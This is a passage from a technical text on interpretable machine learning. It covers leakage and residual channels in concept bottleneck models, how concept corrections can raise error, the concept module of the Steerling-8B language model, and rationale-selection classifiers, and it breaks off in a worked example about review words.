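Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Language models can propose more concepts, but models built on their lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. If users insist on accuracy, the predictor has to receive information from outside the concepts, so researchers should try to control leakage instead of eliminating it.

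Leakage is benign, on this account, if it meets two conditions. Think of the bottleneck as having a part that corrections change, the concept values C̄, and a part R that they leave alone. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

It requires R to hold all the information about the answer that is in the input but not in the true concepts. In the CIFAR-100 example, R would need to supply the 2.32 bits that identify one class in a group of five.

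The other condition, localisation, applies to each concept i. With one R shared by all concepts, it becomes

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | R, C̄₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −i means all concepts except i. The value for "yellow breast" should add as much information about the species, given everything else in the bottleneck, as the true label adds to the other true labels. If R contained its own copy of "yellow breast", the value would add nothing. The predictor could then use the copy, and correcting the value might have no effect.

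To encourage both properties, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss to joint training. For each example, the program replaces all concept values with the true labels c, keeps the residual r(x), and measures the task loss:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(c, r(x)), y).

A short proof connects this loss to sufficiency. Suppose a correction changes only the concept values, and the predictor is flexible enough to learn the right probabilities. Its lowest possible loss is then the uncertainty that remains when it knows C and R:

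H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

Training cannot change H(Y | C), which depends only on the data, so the encoder can lower the loss only by increasing I(Y; R | C). This term cannot exceed I(Y; X | C) because the model computes R from X. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising sufficiency.

There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that neural networks tend to learn the simpler of two equally good solutions. During this training, the predictor regularly receives correct concept values in a fixed place. Reading them there is simpler than learning to encode the same information again in the residual.

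An experiment supports the hypothesis. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary bird classifier with no concept loss, picked 22 neurons, and set them to the true concept labels when computing L_int. Correcting these neurons after training improved the classifier's accuracy. The neurons had also learned to detect the concepts to some extent. When one bird had a concept and another did not, the matching neuron's value was higher for the bird with the concept about 81% of the time, where chance is 50%.

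The main test used the bird task with 22 concepts and a model with 500 free units in its residual channel. Giving this model true concept values improved its accuracy only when it had been trained with L_int. When Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the experiment with all 112 concepts, true values helped even without L_int, so the weakness had shown up because the concept list was incomplete.

The model with 500 free units and L_int classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a strict model with an independently trained predictor. Their concept scores were nearly equal, at 93.7% and 93.9% on the same pairwise measure. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species and found that the two models shared 4.31 of them on average. Two strict models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, while a model with free units but without L_int shared only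 2.01 with the strict model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the more accurate model should not count as interpretable if the strict one does.

### What shared weights and successful corrections leave open

These results contradict the claim that a residual channel always makes corrections useless. They also show that the predictor can weight the named concepts much as a strict model does, even with 500 other units available. They do not establish coverage, which is the share of a prediction that the named concepts account for.

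A unit's contribution to the logit is its weight times its value. Concept values in this model lie between 0 and 1, so a concept with weight 2 contributes at most 2. The 500 free units have no such limit. Suppose five concepts contribute 2 each and every free unit contributes 0.05. The five largest weights could all belong to concepts, but the free units would add 25 to the logit and the concepts only 10. Coverage would be 10/35, or 29%.

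The free units seem to matter a great deal. The accuracy gap of 25.7 points means that the more accurate model is right, and the strict model wrong, on at least 25.7% of the photographs. Since the concept scores are about equally good, the extra correct answers presumably come from the free units or from leakage in the concept values. Some of the information they carry may concern the listed concepts themselves. In Marcou and colleagues' version of the task, wrong concept values reduced the strict model's accuracy more than missing concepts did, and a residual channel can make up for both.

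Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, point out that a model can rely heavily on its concepts, and so respond well to corrections, while also relying heavily on its residual. An improvement after correction shows that the concept values affect the output and, on average, push it in the right direction, but it doesn't show what else produced the original output.

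Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that even a strict model cannot fully explain its predictions when its list of concepts is incomplete. The second point confuses the model's output with the correct answer. A strict model's concept values always determine its output, even when the list is too incomplete to determine the correct answer. An auditor who wants to know why an applicant was refused needs an explanation of the output. The strict model has an advantage here that neither weight overlap nor accuracy measures.

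### Measuring reliance on the residual channel

Debot and Marra propose running a model in two modes, its default mode and a bottleneck mode that replaces the residual with a value that does not depend on the input, such as the residual's average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same answer.

For each of the two loan applicants from earlier, the concepts contributed 0.8 to the logit, and the residuals were +0.4 and −1.0. The average residual is −0.3, so bottleneck mode gives both applicants a logit of 0.5 and approves them. By default, the model approves the first applicant and rejects the second. The score is therefore 50%, and the second applicant's residual caused the rejection.

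A score measured on a sample of 1,000 inputs has a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, according to the formula Debot and Marra use. The 2-point margin in their own example is therefore too narrow.

When Debot and Marra trained several existing designs for accuracy alone, the models relied heavily on their residual channels. This happened even in a task with complete concepts, where the model adds two handwritten digits and the concepts identify both digits. They then added a penalty for differences between the outputs of the two modes. On the task of judging whether a face looks young, the penalty lowered a linear predictor's accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. It also shifted many of the largest weights from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair.

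A model may also need the residual because its predictor is too simple. No weighted sum can express a rule such as "yes if exactly one of two concepts is present", even though the two concepts fully determine the answer. The encoder can use one free unit for "only the first is present" and another for "only the second is present" instead. Adding more basic concepts would not help. Before extending the list, a builder can train a linear and a nonlinear predictor on the true concept labels. If the nonlinear one does much better, the predictor is part of the problem. The builder then has to choose between using a nonlinear predictor, which makes attributions inexact, and keeping the linear one, which leaves a larger contribution from unnamed units.

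Other methods control the residual less directly. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) switches off the whole residual channel at random during training, which pushes the predictor to use concepts where it can. After training, the user can switch the channel off to get a prediction from concepts alone. In Debot and Marra's tests, a similar method reduced reliance on the residual less than their penalty did.

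Zabounidis and colleagues instead try to stop the residual from repeating information in the concepts, for example by penalising correlations between the two. This makes it easier to tell what the residual adds, but the residual can still determine the output using information unrelated to the concepts.

Their tests are useful with any of these designs. The first replaces the concept values with the true ones, the second replaces them with values from another random input, and the third replaces the residual with a random one. If random concept values barely reduce accuracy, the model hardly uses its concepts, and if a random residual reduces accuracy sharply, the model depends on the residual. With the CIFAR-100 groups, a model that loses its residual information should be right no more than about 20% of the time.

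The Sidechannel Independence Score also misses some residuals because it counts only changed answers. If a large residual agrees with the concepts, the score stays at 100%. Coverage would reveal that residual, so a builder should report both measures and the value used to replace the residual.

### Corrections that make the answer worse

Suppose a model's output is 0.6 times a concept value plus a residual, and the target is 1. The concept is present, but the encoder wrongly gives it a value of 0. During training, the residual has learned to compensate for this mistake, and it is 0.9. The output is

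0.6 × 0 + 0.9 = 0.9,

with a squared error of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. Someone now corrects the concept value to 1. The residual stays at 0.9, so the output becomes 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 and the squared error rises to 0.25. The person entered the truth and made the error 25 times larger.

The weight of 0.6 predicted the change in the output exactly, so the model passes the agreement test even though the correction did harm.

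Verghese and colleagues show that corrections can do harm even when leakage is benign. They prove that a correction can increase the expected squared error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as we like.

Their proof constructs a case with two independent yes-or-no concepts, each present half the time. C is on the list and U is missing from it. The correct answer is

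Y = C + bU,

where b is a number greater than 1. The encoder's value Ĉ is wrong with a small probability p. The residual Z is 0 if Ĉ and U are equal and 1 if they differ. The predictor can recover U by comparing Z with Ĉ, and it then adds Ĉ + bU.

If b = 10 and both concepts are present, the correct answer is 11. Suppose the encoder wrongly gives Ĉ = 0. Then Z = 1, because Ĉ and U differ, so the predictor computes U = 1 and outputs 10, with a squared error of 1. After someone corrects Ĉ to 1, Z is still 1, which still means that Ĉ and U differ. The predictor therefore sets U to 0 and outputs 1, with a squared error of 100.

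The correction raises the average error over all inputs from p to b²p, or from 0.01 to 1 when p = 0.01 and b = 10. Localisation holds exactly, because Ĉ adds 1 bit about the answer given Z, as does the true concept. Sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits out of 1. We can make that shortfall as small as we like by choosing a smaller p, then make the harm as large as we like by choosing a larger b.

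The harm has no limit partly because the answers get larger as b grows. Relative to the answer's variance, (1 + b²)/4, the added error always stays below 4p. The case is also artificial, and the theorem does not establish how often trained models behave this way. But it shows that measuring how much information each part of a bottleneck holds cannot establish that corrections are safe, because the outcome also depends on how the predictor combines the parts.

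### Correcting some concepts but not others

L_int would penalise the model in this proof because it measures the error after every listed concept has its true value. In practice, people usually correct only a few concepts. With 50 concepts, there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible sets of corrections, and L_int tests one of them.

Verghese and colleagues define the harm of correcting a set of concepts as the average task loss after those corrections minus the loss before any. Suppose the loss starts at 0.30 and someone corrects three concepts in turn, giving losses of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.20. Correcting all three lowers the loss by 0.10, but stopping after the first raises it by 0.06.

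One likely cause is that partial corrections violate the validity condition. The residual still matches the old concept values, and correcting only one of two related concepts can produce a pair of values that was absent from the predictor's training data.

Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss. At each training step, the program picks a random set of concepts to correct, then one more concept i, and computes

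max(0, loss with S and i corrected − loss with S corrected).

The penalty is zero if the extra correction helps or changes nothing. In the example above, only the first correction incurs a penalty, which is 0.06. If the penalty were zero for every set and every next concept, no order of corrections could do harm on average. The program uses the penalty to train only the residual and the predictor. If it also adjusted the concept values, the model might reduce the penalty by making them less accurate.

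The researchers tested the monotonic loss on birds, using the 80 lists of 50 attributes, a residual of 32 units and 512 random orders of correction for each model. Harm was greater for lists that left more uncertainty about the species. Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198. With L_int, correcting them lowered the task loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding the monotonic loss reduced this share to 51.4% and cut the worst harm from partial correction, averaged over the models, from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

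Most of this harm is tiny. Verghese and colleagues count a state as harmful if it raises the average loss by more than 0.00000001. Even a rise of 0.0054 lowers the geometric mean probability of the right species by only about 0.5%. But each figure is an average over 2,374 test photographs, so a correction that hardly matters on average could still seriously harm the prediction for a particular bird.

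Accuracy stayed near 78% under all three kinds of training. The mean squared error of the concept values rose from 0.141 to 0.156 with L_int, and to 0.146 with both losses. A builder who expects people to correct a few concepts at a time has good reason to use both losses, but should also test the corrections those people are likely to make, since they won't choose concepts at random.

### Updating the residual after a correction

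In the worked example, the correction did harm because the residual kept compensating for a mistake that was no longer there. Marcou and colleagues let the residual change too. Their model learns how the concept scores and residual scores vary together, as a joint normal distribution. When someone corrects the concepts, it moves each residual score to the value it would expect given the new concept scores. With one concept and one residual unit, the rule is

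new residual = old residual + k × (new concept value − old concept value),

where k is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the concept. If the model in the example had learned k = −0.5, correcting the concept from 0 to 1 would move the residual from 0.9 to 0.4. The output would be 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which is exactly right.

On the bird data with 22 concepts, this design reached 68.2% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for a similar model without a residual. When the researchers supplied all the true concept values, accuracy rose above 90%. A linear predictor gets 84.9% from those values alone, so the residual was still adding information. The updating rule alone was not enough. With 500 residual units and no L_int, accuracy hardly changed as the researchers corrected more concepts. Marcou and colleagues note that the model may learn only a weak connection between concepts and residual,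 in which case correcting a concept barely changes the residual.

Updating also changes what a concept attribution has to include. In the example, the contribution table still lists a weight of 0.6, but the correction raises the output only from 0.9 to 1. A reader who used the weight alone would overestimate the effect by 0.5. Predicting it correctly also requires k, which gives 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. In Marcou and colleagues' model, these connections differ from one photograph to the next, so an explanation would have to report them for each prediction.

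## Building the bottleneck into a language model

A short list of concepts leaves much out even for a bird classifier that chooses among 200 species, and a language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Nobody can list the concepts that determine whether a sports report continues with "won" or "beat", so builders either limit the model to classification, where a list can be long enough, or add a channel that carries the information the concepts miss.

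### Classifying text through concepts

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues tried both in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). For classification, they asked ChatGPT to propose concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. They then used a sentence-embedding model, which gives similar texts similar vectors, to score how closely every training text matched every concept. They trained a language model to reproduce these scores, set negative concept values to zero, and fitted a sparse linear predictor on the resulting values. The predictor receives only these values, so the bottleneck is strict and the attributions are exact.

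Before training, they also used the right answers to correct the scores. If ChatGPT had proposed a concept for one class and the text belonged to another, they set the concept's score for that text to zero. The table gives accuracy with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, as the concept encoder.

| Dataset | Without correction | With correction | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
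| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News (news topics) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The correction gained about 3.5 points on average, which Sun and colleagues attribute to more accurate concept scores. But the rule also makes the training targets depend on the answer. One of their examples is a review labelled negative that praises the lobster tails but complains about the price. If ChatGPT had proposed "amazing flavors" as a concept for positive reviews, such a review would get a score of zero for it in the training data. The model would then learn to score something closer to "flavours praised in a review that is positive overall". De Santis and colleagues' test with nonsense bird concepts showed how severe this problem can be, and the test would be easy to repeat on text.

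Removing a concept from the predictor gives a hint of what its value carries. When the researchers removed "overpriced", the predictions for 2,726 Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews clearly described something overpriced. For the other 21%, either that model missed a complaint about the price or the concept's value also carried something besides price.

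Sun and colleagues also asked crowdworkers how well each concept's name fitted the texts that activated it most. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, against 2.75 for a model built with earlier methods. This is some evidence that the concepts' values match their names, but only for the texts that activate them most. In a second task, workers chose the better of two models' explanations of the same prediction. This task measures plausibility, although Sun and colleagues count it as a test of faithfulness.

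### Generating text with a handful of concepts

For generation, Sun and colleagues started from Llama 3 8B and used each dataset's classes as the concepts. The news model had four concepts: world, sport, business and technology. They added an unsupervised layer beside the concept layer, as a residual channel whose units have no assigned meaning. The output layer computes every token's score from both layers.

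A model with such a channel can learn to ignore its concepts. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to recognise the concept from the unsupervised layer, and at the same time trained that layer to prevent this. Information about a concept such as sport then has to come through the concept layer. To test this, they set one concept to 100 and the others to zero, generated text with the model, and used another classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how poorly Llama 3 predicted the text. Lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

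| Dataset | Steering success | Success without the adversarial training | Perplexity | Perplexity, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| AG News | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

The adversarial training made a large difference to control. Perplexity was higher than the ordinary model's on three of the four datasets and nearly double on Yelp. Sun and colleagues consider gaps of this size harmless because the perplexity of text that isn't fluent can reach about 500.

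Four topics explain very little about a sentence, though. The sport concept can raise the scores of "match" and "coach" together, but most of the information for choosing between them has to come from the unsupervised layer. Successful steering doesn't measure how much that layer contributes. The test also meets the validity condition only if values near 100 occurred in training.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

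Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, uses 33,732 concepts instead of the four topics. Madsen and colleagues describe how the company built it. No existing list of concepts suited such a broad range of text, so they produced one with a system called Atlas.

They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences and had a language model, Mistral Small, tag each chunk, which produced 14 million different tags. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 that had no clear common theme, and had Mistral write a name and description for each of the rest. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts. They added about 80 tones of voice, 38 kinds of demographic reference and 8 labels related to alignment. They then trained a smaller model on the tagged chunks and used it to label the whole training text, about 11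 billion chunks.

Mistral also rated the labels from 1 to 5. Its own tags averaged 3.62, but the smaller model's labels, which Steerling learned from, averaged 2.94. Madsen and colleagues point out that 95.5% of chunks averaged at least 2, but a 2 on their scale means a weak or tangential connection. When people rated small samples from the earlier stages, their scores were about 0.4 higher than Mistral's, so Mistral may have rated the labels somewhat too low.

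A language model can invent a fluent name for a meaningless cluster, so the team ran a study with people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest lift,

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w),

which measures how much more often word w appears in chunks labelled with concept c than in text generally. Nine annotators saw only these words, wrote their own name for the concept and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept at all. They found one in 55% of cases and judged 17% of cases incoherent or noisy.

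In the second phase, which covered 34 concepts, eight annotators rated several names for the same word lists without knowing where each name came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The names from Atlas are therefore at least as good as those people write from the same evidence. But the study compared names with words in the labelled text and did not use Steerling's internal values. It supports the cards that readers see, and whether each card matches its variable still needs to be tested separately. Madsen and colleagues say the study does not certify individual concepts.

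### How the model splits its hidden vector

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It learns by filling in masked tokens, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in each block step by step. Because it trains on masked text, deleting a word from its input is a valid intervention.

For every position, the network computes a hidden vector h of 4,096 numbers. The concept module divides this vector into three parts:

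h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

The known part k̂ covers the concepts from Atlas. Each has an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector Kᵢ, and k̂ is the sum of all kᵢKᵢ. The unknown part û has the same form, but its 101,196 concepts have no labels, and the model learns what to use them for. The residual ε is what remains, h − k̂ − û.

The output layer is linear, so known concept i contributes kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) to the logit of token y, where kᵢ is the concept's activation, Kᵢ is its vector, and W_y holds the output weights for that token. For example, if "tennis" would add 1.5 to the logit of "racket" at full activation, it adds 1.2 at an activation of 0.8. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at each position, so up to 128 of the 160 entries in an explanation have no name from Atlas. They can only be named by inspecting them after training, as with the features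 of a sparse autoencoder.

To save memory, the team builds all 101,196 vectors for the unknown concepts from the same 256 directions. The unknown part can therefore vary in at most 256 of the 4,096 dimensions, and many different combinations of unknown concepts can produce the same û.

### Four losses and a supply of true labels

Training minimises the sum of four losses, all with equal weight.

**The language-modelling loss** measures how well the model predicts masked tokens from h̄.

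**The concept loss** compares the known activations with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and does not say which words express the concept, so the program first computes the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Activations of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 at three positions give 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.78. One high activation anywhere in the chunk is enough to make the result high, so this loss does not train the model to locate the concept within the chunk.

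The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to equal h minus the vector built from the true labels, so the unknown concepts learn to reproduce everything the labels leave out.

**The independence loss** penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts, to keep the same information from appearing in both. Covariance measures only linear relationships, so the two parts may still share information, as the uncorrelated concept values discussed earlier did.

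The model's concept activations are poor at first, and the language-modelling loss can later push extra information into them. To guard against both problems, the program replaces k̂ with the vector built from the true labels every time at the start of training and half the time later in pretraining. In a small trial, reducing this share to zero during pretraining made the concepts' favoured words match their names much less well, with a score of about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7.

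No labels are available when people use the model, so it must learn to work without them. During mid-training, which lasts a further 150 billion tokens, the share replaced with labels falls from one half to zero. After that, replacement no longer guards against leakage. The "true" labels are also only the annotating model's output, so they have the faults described above.

### What the extra structure costs

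To measure how much the concept module hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models at several sizes, with and without the module. With the module, the loss fell slightly faster as training compute increased. The exponent relating loss to compute went from −0.060 to −0.070 for the left-to-right models, and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference is an artefact. The concept list has a fixed size, so the module takes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only about 4% in Steerling-8B, and the smallest models are unusually inefficient.

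The company concludes that interpretability adds a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale. The experiments show no sign of a growing penalty, but Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. A direct test would compare Steerling with a matching 8-billion-parameter model without the concept module, but the comparison does not include one. The loss predicted for Steerling from the small models was 2.61, and its actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

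The measures of interpretability also improved with compute. The predictions for Steerling were close for two of the measures discussed below. Concept contribution was 0.876, against a predicted 0.915, and concept alignment was 3.77, against a predicted 3.87. Whether the independence loss was better or worse than expected depends on the formula used to predict it. A formula based on compute alone predicted 2.16, so the actual 1.55 looks better than expected. Another formula, which treats model size and data separately and fits the small models more closely, predicted 0.62, so the result looks worse than expected.

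The next table compares Steerling with other open models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The two columns use different sets of tests.

| Model | Base model, average of 7 tests | Instruction-tuned, average of 6 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
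| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

All of these models used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling, so the company fairly describes the base model as competitive for its budget. After instruction tuning, Steerling trails the three strongest models by 18 to 22 points. The comparison models are well behind current ones, so we can't tell from these figures how much a concept module would lower a frontier model's scores.

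### A bottleneck that lets everything through

Guide Labs first planned a strict design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025). The output layer received only k̂ + û, so every prediction had to pass through known or unknown concepts. The model released two months later also has a residual, which the announcement post, *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026), lists as one of three pathways.

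This changes what the module does. Since ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, the three parts always add up to the original vector:

k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h.

Suppose h = (2, 1), with a known part of (1.5, 0.2) and an unknown part of (0.3, 0.6). The residual is then (0.2, 0.2). If we replace the known part with nonsense, say (−4, 7), the residual becomes (5.7, −6.6) and the sum is still (2, 1). Because the sum doesn't change, the model would write the same text even if every concept activation were wrong.

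Madsen and colleagues state this identity in an appendix. When the residual is kept in full, the module breaks the vector into parts before the output layer but does not restrict it at inference. The concept values appear in the calculation, as the nativeness condition requires, but the residual subtracts exactly what they add. They affect the output only if someone edits them and keeps the old residual.

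The module does influence the model during training. The program sets residual values to zero at random, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in mid-training, which penalises a model that depends on them. The concept vectors therefore help shape h, whereas the random directions discussed earlier would only describe it afterwards. The result resembles a sparse autoencoder trained together with the language model, with a quarter of its features named in advance.

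An operator could restore a strict bottleneck by switching the residual off. Guide Labs reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because of a small trial in which they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without one. That model had a worse loss throughout training and scored about 0.31 instead of 0.36 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 0.25.

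The two results are compatible. The released model was trained with a residual, parts of which were sometimes missing, while the smaller model never had one. Benchmarks can also miss changes, because a multiple-choice score stays the same as long as the right option still ranks first, even if the model would write different words. The test that Debot and Marra propose for classifiers would be more informative here, because it would count how often the model chooses the same token with and without the residual.

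### What the 87.6% includes

Concept contribution, the company's main measure of coverage, is the formula mentioned earlier that counts unknown concepts as covered:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|),

where each term is the total contribution of that part. Averaged over held-out text, it was 0.851 after pretraining, 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after instruction tuning.

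Named concepts may therefore account for much less than 87.6% of the prediction. Suppose the three contributions have magnitudes of 7.76, 1.00 and 1.24, where the first is from named concepts. The measure is (7.76 + 1.00)/10 = 0.876, and named concepts account for 78%. If we swap the first two numbers, the measure stays the same but the share of named concepts drops to 10%. Neither the technical report nor the release post gives this share separately, so 87.6% is only an upper limit on it.

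In one of the small trials, giving each unknown concept its own unrestricted vector, and changing nothing else, raised concept contribution from about 0.80 to 0.90, which suggests that the unknown part matters. The reconstruction loss also suggests this, since it trains the unknown part to capture whatever the labels miss. For an auditor, much of the unknown part poses the same problem as the residual, because it affects the output but has no name fixed before training to identify its meaning.

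Even a high known share could mislead, because the model's choice depends on differences between logits. Take two candidate tokens with these invented contributions:

| | Concepts | Residual | Logit | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 94% |
| Token B | 5.1 | −0.2 | 4.9 | 96% |

The concepts account for at least 94% of each logit, but on their own they would put B ahead of A by 0.1. The residual adds 0.5 in A's favour, which puts A ahead by 0.4. If only these two tokens were possible, A would have a probability of about 60% with the residual and 48% without it.

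Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a concept that raises every token's logit by 5 makes the contribution figure look excellent without affecting the choice of token. A better measure would apply the same formula to the difference between the logits of the chosen token and its closest rival. In the example, the concepts' share of that difference is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%.

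### Whether the values match their names

For the interpretation condition, Madsen and colleagues report concept alignment. They multiply a concept's vector by the output weights, list the tokens it raises most, and have Mistral rate how well these tokens match the concept's name and description. The mid-trained model averaged 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that a significant number of the tokens are off topic and 4 means that most tokens fit, with minor noise.

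The alignment score uses only the concept's vector and the output weights, so it measures how an active concept affects the output but not when the concept becomes active. If the activation for "tennis" rose at random, or also rose for golf, its alignment score would not change. The score also would not reveal leakage, such as slightly higher activations for texts by a certain kind of author.

The concept loss does measure activation, but its value of 0.002 is weak evidence that the activations match the labels. Each chunk has only about eight labels out of 33,732 possible ones, so a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8/33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022. Guide Labs also reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in held-out text, which is stronger evidence. An AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than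 a randomly chosen negative one, so the activations clearly track the labels, though they could also carry other information.

The known and unknown parts became less separate in the last stage, instruction tuning. The independence loss had fallen from 1.91 to 1.55 in mid-training but then rose to 2.86, even though concept contribution and alignment both improved slightly. Madsen and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that concepts may appear differently in questions and answers than in ordinary documents.

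The technical report limits its guarantee to particular attributions, but the release post claims that Steerling can trace its output to the training data that "drove the output". According to the report, the method retrieves similar passages and does not estimate their causal influence.

### Steering is a different intervention

If we set "tennis" to zero inside the concept module and hold the residual fixed, the logit of "racket" falls by exactly 1.2, the amount attributed to "tennis".

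Steerling's steering works differently. To make the model write about a concept, the program takes the concept's vector, scales it to length one as e_c, and adds it to the hidden vector at every masked position and in every layer from a chosen one onwards:

h ← h + γe_c,

where γ is the strength. The later layers process the altered vector nonlinearly, so the addition can change other concepts, the residual and the attention paid to other words. The 1.2 in the attribution says nothing about the size of these effects. The boosted activation does not even contribute separately to the output, because the model recalculates the residual and the three parts add up to the altered h. Steering acts through the hidden vector itself, and the concept module supplies only the direction.

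The team tested steering on 72 concepts and used Mistral to score each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

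Steering the pretrained model expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it considerably reduced quality. Madsen and colleagues attribute both this and the inactive concepts mentioned earlier to the fact that concept vectors were not added during pretraining. In mid-training, the team therefore inserted four short phases that added concept vectors at words expressing those concepts. One loss trained the matching activation to rise, and another trained the output to favour words typical of the concept. This gave the model practice with steering, and the scores improved. The second loss also means that concept alignment is now directly supervised, although Madsen and colleagues say it is not when they introduce the measure.

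Suppression also departs from the attribution by leaving out a concept's negative contributions. When the team subtracted the whole contribution of a concept for academic and commercial publishing, words about publishing became less likely, as intended, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The concept had been lowering their logits, so removing it raised them, which is consistent with the attribution. To avoid this, the program subtracts only the positive contributions and also pushes the earlier hidden vectors away from the concept. Someone who used this method to check the attribution for "breakpoints" would wrongly conclude that the attribution was incorrect. A proper check sets the activation to zero inside the module, keeps the old residual and compares the logits of every token.

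## Using text as the bottleneck

A concept bottleneck needs a list of concepts and evidence that each value matches its name. Text seems to avoid both requirements because people can already read it. A builder can route a prediction through a few words taken from the input, a short program or a written argument. One part of the model produces the text and another computes the output from it, much like a concept encoder and a predictor. Builders can make the step from text to output strict, but the step from input to text usually remains as opaque as a concept encoder.

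### Selecting the words a model may read

In 2016, Lei and colleagues split a text classifier into two networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks some of its words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. If x is the text, the output is

m_p(h ⊙ x), with h = m_s(x).

Here m_s is the selector, m_p is the predictor, and h marks each word with a one or a zero. The operation ⊙ deletes the words marked zero.

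Researchers generally accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object that the selector reads the whole text, so it can determine the answer itself and signal it through its choice of words. For example, if it picks a word near the beginning of every positive review and near the end of every negative one, the predictor can get every answer right from the positions alone. A person who reads the selected words then learns nothing about why the model gave its answer.

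Jacovi and Goldberg looked for such signals by training a separate network to predict each model's decisions from h alone, without the words. The table compares Lei and colleagues' method, which trains both parts together, with that of Jain and colleagues (2020), which trains them one after the other.

| Data | Guessing | Lei and colleagues | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0% | 69.1% | 54.2% |
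| Film reviews (SST-2) | 50.0% | 59.7% | 52.2% |
| News topics (AG News) | 25.0% | 41.4% | 35.4% |

Separate training weakened the signal on these datasets but didn't remove it, and on one other dataset it made the signal stronger. Counts of commas, dashes, capital letters and similar features in the selected words also helped predict the decisions. These results show that the design doesn't prevent the predictors from using such patterns but, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, they don't prove that the predictors did.

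The selected words can also mislead when the predictor reads them as ordinary words. Jacovi and Goldberg use the example of a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. We can illustrate the problem with two words from the review, "Iran" and "disappointed", and some invented numbers.

Suppose 1,000 training reviews contain "disappointed", but only 700 of them are negative because people also write "not disappointed". "Iran" also appears in 200 of the 1,000, and 190 of those are negative. A review containing "disappointed" is therefore negative 70% of the time, and one containing both words is negative 95% of the time. The builder has trained the selector to choose words that people would highlight, and nobody would highlight "Iran".

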